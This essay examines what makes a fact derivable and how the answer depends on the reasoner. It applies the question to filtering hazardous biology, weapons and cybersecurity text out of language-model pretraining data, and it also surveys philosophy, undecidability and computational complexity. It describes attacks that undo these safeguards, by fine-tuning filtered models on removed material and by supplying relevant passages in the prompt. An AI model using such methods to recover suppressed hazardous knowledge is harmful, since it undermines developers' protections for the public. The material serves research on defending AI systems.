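# Derivability in Principle and in Practice, and How It Depends on the Reasoner

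## What does it mean for a fact to be derivable, and why does it matter for training data?

A fact is derivable when a reasoner can work it out from what it already knows, without observing it or being told. For example, a person can derive the product of two large numbers from the rules of arithmetic, but usually has to be told a stranger's middle name. In the strict sense used in logic, a statement is derivable from a set of axioms if a finite chain of permitted inference steps leads from the axioms to the statement. This definition ignores how long the chain is and who has to follow it. Both matter a good deal outside logic, including to AI developers. Some developers now delete hazardous text before they train a model, but deleting it does little good if the model can work out what the text contained.

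A fact, stated to some precision, is derivable if a given reasoner can reliably arrive at it from a given set of premises, within a set budget of computation, time and money, and with a set level of experimental access. The reasoner can be a person, a model, or a model together with its tools and helpers. The premises are the facts, laws and data from which the derivation starts, and experimental access means the measurements that the reasoner can make or have others make for it. The definition requires reliability to exclude lucky guesses.

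If any of these is missing, the claim that a fact is derivable is incomplete, just as "ten minutes away" is incomplete without a starting point and a means of transport. Two shorter expressions are still useful. A fact is derivable in principle if the premises settle it, however much work the derivation takes, and derivable in practice if a stated reasoner can reach it within a stated budget. If the premises leave the fact open, information is missing, and more computation cannot supply it.

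More true premises, a larger budget or more measurements can expand what a reasoner can derive, and they don't reduce it as long as the reasoner can ignore what it doesn't need. A fact that can't be derived today may therefore become derivable later, but the reverse rarely happens.

### Four examples

Suppose someone multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the result, a 2,048-bit number about 617 digits long. The number determines the primes, because every whole number above one has exactly one factorisation into primes. Checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication, but finding the primes on ordinary computers with the best published methods would take far more computation than anyone has. A large enough quantum computer would make it feasible, and the person who chose the primes already knows them.

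The second example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Suppose the row starts with one black cell, and the question is what it looks like after a million steps. The rule and the starting row determine the answer. The pattern may be two million cells wide by then, and a full run updates about a trillion cells. A person who updated one cell per second would need some 32,000 years. A laptop needs minutes, since it can handle many cells in one operation. For some rules a formula gives the answer almost at once, while others appear to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method is much faster than running every step.

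The boiling point of a known compound is less clear-cut. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C at normal pressure. The laws of quantum mechanics and statistical physics, together with the molecule's structure and a few measured constants, determine this in principle, but an accurate calculation has to model the attractions among very many molecules. A chemist can estimate it much more easily by taking the midpoint between the boiling points of methanol, the next smaller alcohol (about 65 °C), and 1-propanol, the next larger (about 97 °C). This gives 81 °C, which is three degrees too high. Whether that counts as deriving the boiling point depends on the precision required. Anyone with a sample, a heater and a thermometer can also measure it directly.

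Suppose a museum acquires a teapot and a clerk gives it the catalogue number 418207. The number can't be derived from facts about teapots or physics. A reasoner who knows only that it has six digits faces a million possibilities, so about 20 bits of information are missing. The reasoner can get them in a second by reading the label, but a faster computer wouldn't help. A reasoner who also knew that the museum numbers objects in order of arrival, and had seen the entries on either side, could narrow the choice to a handful or even to one, but only by starting from different premises.

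### Why developers filter training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining filtering means removing some of that text before this stage begins, and the filtering criterion is the rule for choosing which text to remove. Typically a classifier, often a small language model, scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold.

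The main alternative is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse or to "unlearn". Such training often leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which at most a few hundred steps of further training undid such safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their weights, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

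Derivability already complicates checking whether unlearning has worked. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that gives an attacker some of the facts a model should have lost, which the attacker uses to try to recover other facts from the model. The test works only if nobody can guess those other facts from the ones given, so it needs facts like the catalogue number. With facts like the boiling point, a correct answer could mean either that the model kept the fact or that it worked it out afresh.

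### The two main experiments

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One model received the full data. For the others, they removed documents on areas of biology with potential for misuse. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and let some back in. The classifier used less than 1% of the training computation.

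To measure the effect, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to hazardous material. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, where random guessing should score 25%. They therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, and their general knowledge showed no loss.

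The group then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the kind of text that the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. The safeguards that the group had added after training were weaker than filtering by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which fits the view that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than having it suppressed.

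In absolute terms, each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, noting that the question sets and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

A last test is more directly relevant to derivation. The group wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models now answered well. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

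Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the second experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted information about weapons of mass destruction. They compared several classifiers and chose a small fine-tuned one, because the most accurate was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filtered model kept

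(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and this is the source of the headline figure, a 33% relative reduction. Benchmarks of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The absolute change was 2.9 percentage points, in a model that had not known much about the subject to begin with. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to find out how much of the lost capability an attacker could recover by fine-tuning or by supplying material in the prompt.

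Both experiments measured what a model could recall or recognise, and O'Brien and colleagues also measured how fast it could relearn. Neither tested whether a much stronger model could re-derive the removed material. In the main tests, the models had no premises beyond their own weights and almost no budget for reasoning, since they only picked or rated answers. In the test with abstracts, the premises included the answer itself. A test of derivation needs premises that imply the answer without stating it, and enough time for the model to work through them. A 6.9-billion-parameter model without instruction training would probably have failed such a test with or without filtering, so its failure would have been weak evidence about today's best models.

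Later experiments have slightly extended the range of model sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, reaching the same skill at predicting medical text took about 7,000 times as much computation as with unfiltered data. This is good evidence against the worry that bigger models learn everything anyway from the scraps a filter misses. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can reconstruct removed knowledge from other material, because a 1.8-billion-parameter model can reconstruct very little of medicine from the rest of science. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein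 Language Models*, found that strict filtering also became more effective with size in models trained on protein sequences. But even in their largest model, fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing.

The only case at the scale of current leading models relies on a company's own figures. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it had curbed the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the practice tasks used later in training. On its internal test the model scored 81%, against 90.5% without these measures, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Most of the ability remained, but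 the scores cannot show why. The filter may have missed relevant text, general programming skill may be enough for most of the test, or the model may have worked out techniques it never read about.

### Keeping the laws and removing the particulars

Developers who filter training data have to decide how much to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) interpret the published experiments as showing that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. But filtering out an entire field also removes knowledge that doctors, students and researchers want the model to have.

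An attractive compromise is to keep the general laws of a science in the training data and remove only the particular facts that a model could not derive from them. A model trained this way could still reason about chemistry, for example, but it could not recover the missing facts by reasoning.

The closest thing to published support is a conjecture in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* about why filtering suppresses technical knowledge but does little against problems such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can find scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. That may well be right, but a fact can be rare in the training data and still easy to derive. The boiling point of an obscure alcohol might appear in a single document, and a model that had never seen that document could estimate it from the boiling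 points of similar alcohols. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) makes the suitably conditional argument that removing memorised facts deals with the danger if the danger comes from memorisation.

The compromise wrongly treats "could not work out" as having one fixed answer. Of the four examples, only the catalogue number comes close to having one, and even there a reasoner with the neighbouring entries needs little more. A model that must answer at once cannot work out the state of the automaton, but the same model can do so easily if it can run a program. For the boiling point, the answer depends on the precision required, which other compounds the model has read about, and whether a laboratory will make a measurement for it. Only the person who chose the prime factors can know them until someone builds the right machine or finds a better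 algorithm. Technical knowledge worth filtering is rarely as arbitrary as a catalogue number, because people first discovered most of it by reasoning and experiment.

A reader raised much the same objection when O'Brien announced the 2025 results online. The reader argued that a filtered model might still reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science if a user described the desired effect without naming the thing itself, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to cripple the model's science or its reasoning. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on newer research into removable knowledge, lists a related unsolved problem, which is that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data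 that passed a filter.

The choice is harder because a developer filters the data once, before training, and must judge then what the model will be unable to work out. After an open-weight release, users can add search, code execution, other models and as much computing power as they can afford, and nobody can withdraw the weights if the judgement turns out to be wrong. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk from search tools because a person could use the same tools without the model. By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind. In a post on his own page, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he describes the earlier view as a product of the chatbot era and says that he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents in programming, which he already knew how to do. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". This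 is a forecast from someone who knows the method well, but no published experiment has tested it yet. A developer who wants to act on it would have to say which future reasoner the filter is meant to withstand, or find a criterion that does not depend on the reasoner.

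## What would an ideal reasoner be able to derive?

We can define derivability without naming a particular person or model by imagining a reasoner that never runs out of time or memory and never makes a mistake. Whatever it could work out from a set of premises would count as derivable in principle, no matter how fast real computers are. Scientists and philosophers have imagined such reasoners for more than two centuries, and they disagree about how much one would need to be told.

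### Laplace's intelligence

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the situation of every object at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, in the future or the past. He wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance.

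The intelligence therefore needs two kinds of premises, the laws and the state of the world, and the state is by far the larger. In Newton's mechanics, predicting the motion of N particles takes the laws plus 6N numbers, since each particle has three coordinates for its position and three for its velocity. The laws are compatible with any values of these numbers. For a planet orbiting the Sun, for example, the laws imply that

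T² = a³

where T is the length of the planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. A planet at a = 5.2 must have a year of √(5.2³) ≈ 11.9 Earth years. That the Sun has a planet there, namely Jupiter, does not follow from the law, and somebody had to look.

Laplace's own main example was the return of a comet. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. Clairaut predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the start of April 1759, and it did so in mid-March. Without the earlier sightings, he could not have derived the comet's existence from Newton's laws.

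An ideal reasoner given only the laws could derive a huge number of conditional facts, about what would happen if matter were arranged in a certain way, but hardly any facts about how matter is arranged. It could not work out the museum's catalogue number or how many planets the Sun has. But the boiling point of ethanol is a conditional fact, since it describes what a liquid made of certain molecules would do when heated. Much technical knowledge has the same form, so removing the particulars but keeping the laws would hide very little of it from an ideal reasoner.

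On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, even the laws of physics and the complete state of a radioactive atom give only probabilities for when it will decay, so no reasoner, including Laplace's, could derive the moment of decay from them.

### Broad's archangel

Laplace assumed that the laws of simple systems also govern complicated ones. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) that this is a further premise. Someone who knows how much water each of two taps delivers alone can't assume that together they deliver the sum, because if they share a pipe, each will run more slowly when both are open. To predict a whole from its parts, a reasoner also needs a law of composition, which states how the separate behaviours combine. People learn such laws by studying other combinations.

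A person who knows mechanics and is told how a clock is built can predict what it will do without ever having seen one. Chemistry seemed different to Broad. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to examine a sample, no matter how much one already knew about silver, chlorine and their other compounds.

Broad wanted to separate this kind of ignorance from difficulty with the mathematics, which he called a "trivial qualification" for his purpose. He therefore imagined a "mathematical archangel" that could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If one set of laws and one law of composition cover all matter, a view he called mechanism, the archangel could deduce the whole of chemistry without looking at any samples. The alternative, which he called emergence, is that some compounds have irreducible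 laws of their own. In that case, the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride any better than a chemist who had never seen it. Broad did not claim to know which view was true of chemistry.

He did think that the archangel could not deduce one kind of fact even if mechanism is true, and his example was the smell of ammonia. The archangel could then deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, in what proportions, and that the resulting gas dissolves readily in water. It could also predict the changes in the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it, it could not know what the smell is like, or even that there would be one.

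The chemical example soon became outdated. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists now calculate many properties of small molecules before anyone has made them. Philosophers still argue about whether the archangel could derive the smell. This exception matters little for technical knowledge, because it concerns what an experience is like, and the archangel could still derive how matter behaves.

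### All truths from a few kinds of truth

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a modern successor to these ideas in *Constructing the World* (2012). His thesis, which he calls scrutability, is that ideal reasoning could reach every truth from a "compact" class of basic truths. According to Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, a class is compact if it uses only a few families of expressions and involves no trivialising trick, such as coding the entire state of the world into one number. His main candidate, PQTI, has four parts:

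- P, the physical truths, about both particles and large objects;
- Q, the truths about conscious experience;
- T, a statement that this is all there is;
- I, "indexical" truths, such as which person I am and what time it is now.

Q covers Broad's exception by including the smell of ammonia in the base, so nobody has to derive it. I locates the reasoner, like the "you are here" mark on a map. T is needed because a reasoner can't use a list of everything that exists to rule out ghosts without also knowing that the list is complete.

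Chalmers distinguishes several versions of the thesis. In the simplest, a reasoner who knew the base would be in a position to know every other truth. This fails in odd cases such as "Nobody knows all the physical truths", which is presumably true but would become false as soon as a reasoner knew the base. A second version avoids the problem by requiring only that the reasoner be able to know a conditional, that if the base truths hold, then so does the truth in question. The strongest version adds that the justification for this conditional does not depend on experience.

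To make the conditional version plausible, Chalmers imagines a "cosmoscope", a virtual-reality device that conveys all the information in P, Q and I. Someone who could use it without limit could find out who made the museum's teapot and whether the maker had lied about its age. He then argues for the strongest version by "frontloading". If the reasoner relies on some evidence to get from the base to a conclusion, Chalmers adds that evidence to the base. The inference then needs no outside support, and since the evidence is a truth, it should already follow from the original base. This argument requires a clean separation between what a reasoner believes about the world and how it reasons. But experience also teaches people which inferences to trust, and it is unclear whether everything they learn this way could be written down as extra premises.

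The derivations also go beyond formal logic. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a description of the whole world from a very small vocabulary. As Polger notes in a review of Chalmers's book, the failure of that project showed that standard deductive logic was not enough to build such a description. Chalmers's reasoner also uses its grasp of concepts, for example when it decides whether an arrangement of matter counts as a teapot.

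A compact base uses a limited variety of concepts, but it can contain as many facts as the universe requires. P covers every speck of ink on the teapot, so the catalogue number follows from PQTI almost immediately. If Chalmers is right, a few kinds of truth are enough to derive all the others, but no training corpus comes close to containing P.

The idealisation removes limits on speed, memory and attention, and it assumes that the reasoner could take in a description of the whole universe. It also removes error, so the ideal reasoner gets every step right, however long the derivation. This matters because errors accumulate over many steps. Laplace calculated that if a report passes through twenty witnesses, each with a probability of 9/10 of passing it on correctly, the probability that it survives is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. He warned that long chains of probable inferences become less reliable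 in a similar way. A person or a model that gets each step of a derivation right nine times in ten, and never checks its work, would complete twenty steps correctly about one time in eight.

### Derivable from which theory?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defined emergence relative to a theory, a way of dividing a whole into parts, and a list of attributes of those parts. A property of the whole is emergent, relative to these choices, if the theory and the listed attributes do not imply it. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected the idea that some properties are underivable in themselves.

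What a reasoner can derive can depend on the choice of parts, attributes and theory. The volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks by addition, but not from the volumes of its molecules. If the listed attributes of hydrogen include that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen, the transparency of water follows trivially. If someone dips strips of copper and zinc in sulphuric acid and joins them with a wire, a reasoner can predict the resulting current only by using a theory that covers batteries.

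Hempel and Oppenheim criticised Broad by name. As a counterexample, they cited Dmitri Mendeleev's 1871 prediction of an undiscovered element and several properties of its compounds, which he based on regularities among the known elements. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886. Mendeleev had expected its chloride to boil a little below 100 °C, and it boils at about 86 °C. This refutes the claim that nobody can learn anything about a compound without a sample of it. It weakens the rest of Broad's account less, because he accepted that chemists find regularities by swapping one element for a similar one, such as bromine for chlorine. He insisted that they have to learn those regularities from compounds, and Mendeleev did rely on compounds that other chemists had already studied.

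Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that when we call a property emergent, we are describing the limits of our knowledge at the time, and that the property may stop being emergent once we have a better theory.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt had a different objection to talk of what is possible "in principle", which was that it does not describe how scientists work. In *Reductionism and its heuristics*, Wimsatt (2006) advised being suspicious of such claims in empirical subjects, because they are a reliable sign that nobody has yet done the thing in practice. He also asked how anyone could establish such claims outside logic and mathematics. Even the derivations physicists do carry out would not satisfy a logician. Physicists recover Newton's mechanics from special relativity by letting speeds become negligible compared with the speed of light, and such an approximation does not guarantee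 that true premises lead to an exactly true conclusion.

Scientists also don't usually derive large things from small ones. Around 1902, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that Mendel's factors of heredity, now called genes, are located on chromosomes. The historian and philosopher Lindley Darden later listed ten correspondences between the two. According to Wimsatt, biologists could have known only three of them at the time, and the rest began as predictions. For example, organisms have more inherited traits than chromosomes, so several factors must share a chromosome, and those factors should tend to be inherited together. The premises came from both microscopy and breeding experiments, and biologists predicted facts about heredity from facts about chromosomes as well as the reverse. Wimsatt adds in a later chapter, *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, that limited beings make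 their conclusions reliable by reaching them in several independent ways. A single mistake can invalidate a long deduction.

Defenders of derivability in principle can accept most of this. Hempel and Oppenheim's definition refers to a theory, a division into parts and a list of attributes, but not to a reasoner. Once those three are fixed, logic determines whether the property follows, and the answer is the same for everybody. New theories can change which premises are available without changing what follows from each set of premises. The properties of silver chloride, for example, did not follow from the chemical laws known in 1925, but as far as anyone can tell, they do follow from the quantum mechanics that physicists were working out at the time.

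Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, defends the objectivity of emergence in another way. Some people hold that emergence is subjective because it depends on what surprises the observer. Zwirn replaces surprise with computational irreducibility, which he defines by the steps that any machine of a standard type must go through to compute a result. This definition does not refer to an observer, although he acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that the best-known candidates satisfy it.

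The defenders can also answer Wimsatt's question, at least in mathematics. People can prove that premises settle a fact without being able to derive that fact, as with the prime factors of the 617-digit number. The question is harder to answer in empirical subjects. Chemists believe that the laws of physics determine the boiling point of ethanol because calculations from those laws have succeeded for simpler systems. Those successes are strong evidence, but the conclusion about ethanol is an extrapolation from cases that people have worked out.

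Once the premises are fixed, what can be derived from them in principle is objective, but it depends heavily on who chooses the premises. Derivability in principle also doesn't determine what a limited reasoner will find.

### Knowing every theorem

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka ran into this last problem when he founded epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, with *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the standard version of his approach, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the person knows. The definition has a startling consequence, which logicians call logical omniscience. Take a pupil, Ana, who has learned the axioms of arithmetic:

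1. Ana knows the axioms, A.
2. A implies the theorem T, that 8,633 = 89 × 97.
3. There is therefore no possible world in which A is true and T is false.
4. A is true in every world compatible with what Ana knows, so T is true in all of them too.
5. By the definition, Ana knows T.

If K means "Ana knows that" and ⊨ means "implies", then K(A) and A ⊨ T together give K(T). The argument doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so Ana also knows the factorisation of the 617-digit number. She knows every other theorem that follows from the axioms too, including those that nobody has proved yet.

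Hintikka knew that people do not notice everything their knowledge implies. He suggested that someone who denies a consequence of what she knows is in an indefensible position, because another person could argue her out of it using only what she already knows. On this reading, the logic describes the deductive closure of Ana's knowledge, which is everything that follows from it under the rules of inference. A filter designed against a reasoner with this kind of knowledge would have to treat 8,633 and the 617-digit number alike, because the two differ only for a reasoner with limited time and memory.

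### Questions that no algorithm settles

Ana is omniscient by definition, but the definition does not explain how she would find the answers. Suppose instead that a reasoner has unlimited time and memory but must follow an algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions such as a computer program. This reasoner cannot settle some questions even when its premises determine the answers.

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Cells live or die at each step according to how many living neighbours they have. The rules and the starting pattern determine everything that follows, yet Zwirn notes that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. If a pattern does die out, the reasoner will find out by running it. If it doesn't, the reasoner may run it forever without learning that it never will. The reasoner can settle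 some cases early, for instance by noticing that a pattern repeats, but no single method settles them all. Such problems are called undecidable. The classic example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever stop.

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf found the same obstacle in a basic question of quantum physics, whether a material has a spectral gap. A material has a gap if lifting it out of its lowest-energy state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, and is gapless if arbitrarily small amounts are enough. The difference affects how the material behaves at low temperatures.

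Cubitt and his colleagues studied idealised materials made of identical quantum particles on an infinite flat grid, where each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours. A finite table of numbers describes the interaction completely. They showed how to construct such a table for any program, so that the lowest-energy state encodes a run of the program and the material's gap depends on whether the program ever stops. An algorithm that could determine in every case whether a material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. If Broad's archangel had to follow an algorithm, it could know every microscopic detail of these materials and still fail to deduce one of their large-scale properties.

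Undecidability rules out a single method for all cases, but by itself it leaves open whether a reasoner could find a separate proof for each. The same paper shows that a reasoner cannot do this from any fixed set of axioms that is consistent and that an algorithm can list. For any such set, there is some material whose gap can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

The result depends on the grid being infinite. For any finite piece of material, an algorithm can calculate the energies to any required precision, given enough time. But calculations on small pieces may mislead, because a material can appear to have a gap until the piece exceeds some enormous size and then turn out to have none. No algorithm can give that size in every case. Real samples are finite, so the theorem does not make any particular laboratory measurement impossible to calculate.

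There is more than one kind of ideal reasoner. If Laplace's intelligence could survey an endless run of the Game of Life all at once, it would know whether a given pattern survives. A reasoner that must follow the run step by step might never know, even with the same premises and unlimited time.

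## When does the cost of computation put a derivable fact out of reach?

In Hintikka's logic, the pupil Ana counts as knowing every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, however long it would take her to find it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the time needed helps determine what it means to know something.

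He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people who are asked whether 43 × 37 = 1,591 can soon say yes, perhaps by noticing that (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. They struggle when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Someone who tried dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would reach 37 on the twelfth attempt.

Aaronson suggests that knowing the answer to such a question means having a method that answers a family of similar questions in a reasonable time. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time), and inefficient if it grows exponentially. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Trying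 the primes in order, which took twelve attempts for 1,591, could take more than 10³⁰⁰ for the 617-digit number, and even the best published factoring methods for ordinary computers are not efficient.

The same idea explains what mathematicians mean by a known prime. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime is just as definite, and a computer would find it eventually, but nobody called it known. Mathematicians had a quick method for writing out the digits of 2^43,112,609 − 1 but not of its successor. A text can therefore specify an answer that the reader still can't use.

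Aaronson shows that knowledge of methods need not grow out of control as Ana's knowledge of theorems did. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some functions that are clearly quick to compute, such as addition and multiplication, and some rules for combining quick functions into new ones. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. If factoring has no efficient method, Ana could master all of these functions and still be unable to factor large numbers.

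Aaronson does not think this solves the whole problem, because the same question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general and trivial as a question about numbers that end in zero, so how hard it is for Ana depends on whether she notices the zero.

### Finding and checking

Factoring is one of many problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026. At that time, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had just published competing proofs about a related mathematical question.

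The logician Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that much depends on whether proofs can be found quickly. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols. Checking a proposed proof is routine, so a computer could in principle go through all the candidates, but even with an alphabet of two symbols there are about 10³⁰¹ of them. If P equalled NP and the method were fast enough, a machine could find a proof in a reasonable time whenever there was one. P = NP alone would not guarantee this, because a method whose running time grew as n¹⁰⁰ would still be too slow in practice.

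Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either. Every estimate of the computation it requires is based on the best known method, and methods improve. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind found a way to factor 1,024-bit numbers with less computation, while 2,048-bit numbers like the one with 617 digits remained infeasible to factor.

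A few weeks later the US National Security Agency urged organisations to replace their encryption at once, after AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that weaken some systems in use. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, notes that no company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, a widely used method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the agency also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. They can't derive the contents today, but they are betting that they will be able to while the information is still useful.

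In July 2026 an AI model found an answer that mathematicians had sought for more than eighty years, and anyone can check it with a page of algebra. The question is about polynomial maps, which send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first one. The first map would then never send two points to the same place.

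Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives a map with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A similarly easy calculation shows that the other two coordinates are zero.

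Finding the map is much harder. The determinant for a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides its constant term, and all of them must be zero. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients that one can choose in a polynomial of degree seven in three variables, and concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients. Even if a searcher had guessed that these were all whole numbers between −12 and 12, there would have been about 10⁵⁰³ maps to search.

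Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the map with the company's Claude Fable model and announced it in a very casual post on X, according to Monash Lens in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Computer-checked proofs appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) added an independent one. The map's three polynomials take up fewer than a hundred characters, and the fact that they give a counterexample already followed from rules of algebra that every mathematician knew.

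### What a hint is worth

Complexity theory describes how the amount of computation needed grows across a family of questions, so it is awkward to apply when a developer filtering training data has to judge particular facts. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps by Aaronson's figure, but the problem technically counts as efficiently solvable because that number is fixed. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, also point out that the fastest program for any single answer just prints it.

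The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that deals with this by charging for the length of the program as well as its running time:

Kt(x|B) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that produce x from B

Here x is the answer, B is the background information the program can use, |p| is the program's length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm is base 2, so doubling a program's running time adds one to its score. A program that prints the answer directly runs quickly but has to contain the answer, which adds to its length.

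Two older measures each leave something out. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces x, however long that program runs. By that measure, the prime factors of the 617-digit number contain almost no information beyond the number itself, because a very short program could find them by trying every divisor. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time that shortest program takes to run, which here would be astronomically long.

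Suppose the answer is a string of 80 bits, and the background includes a quick test that recognises it. There are 2⁸⁰ possible strings. A computer that makes 10¹² checks a second would need

2⁸⁰ / 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 38,000 years

to go through them all. If someone reveals the first 20 bits, 2⁶⁰ strings remain, and the search takes about 13 days. With the first 40 bits it takes about a second. Cheaper computation shortens all these searches, but it doesn't change the ratios between them.

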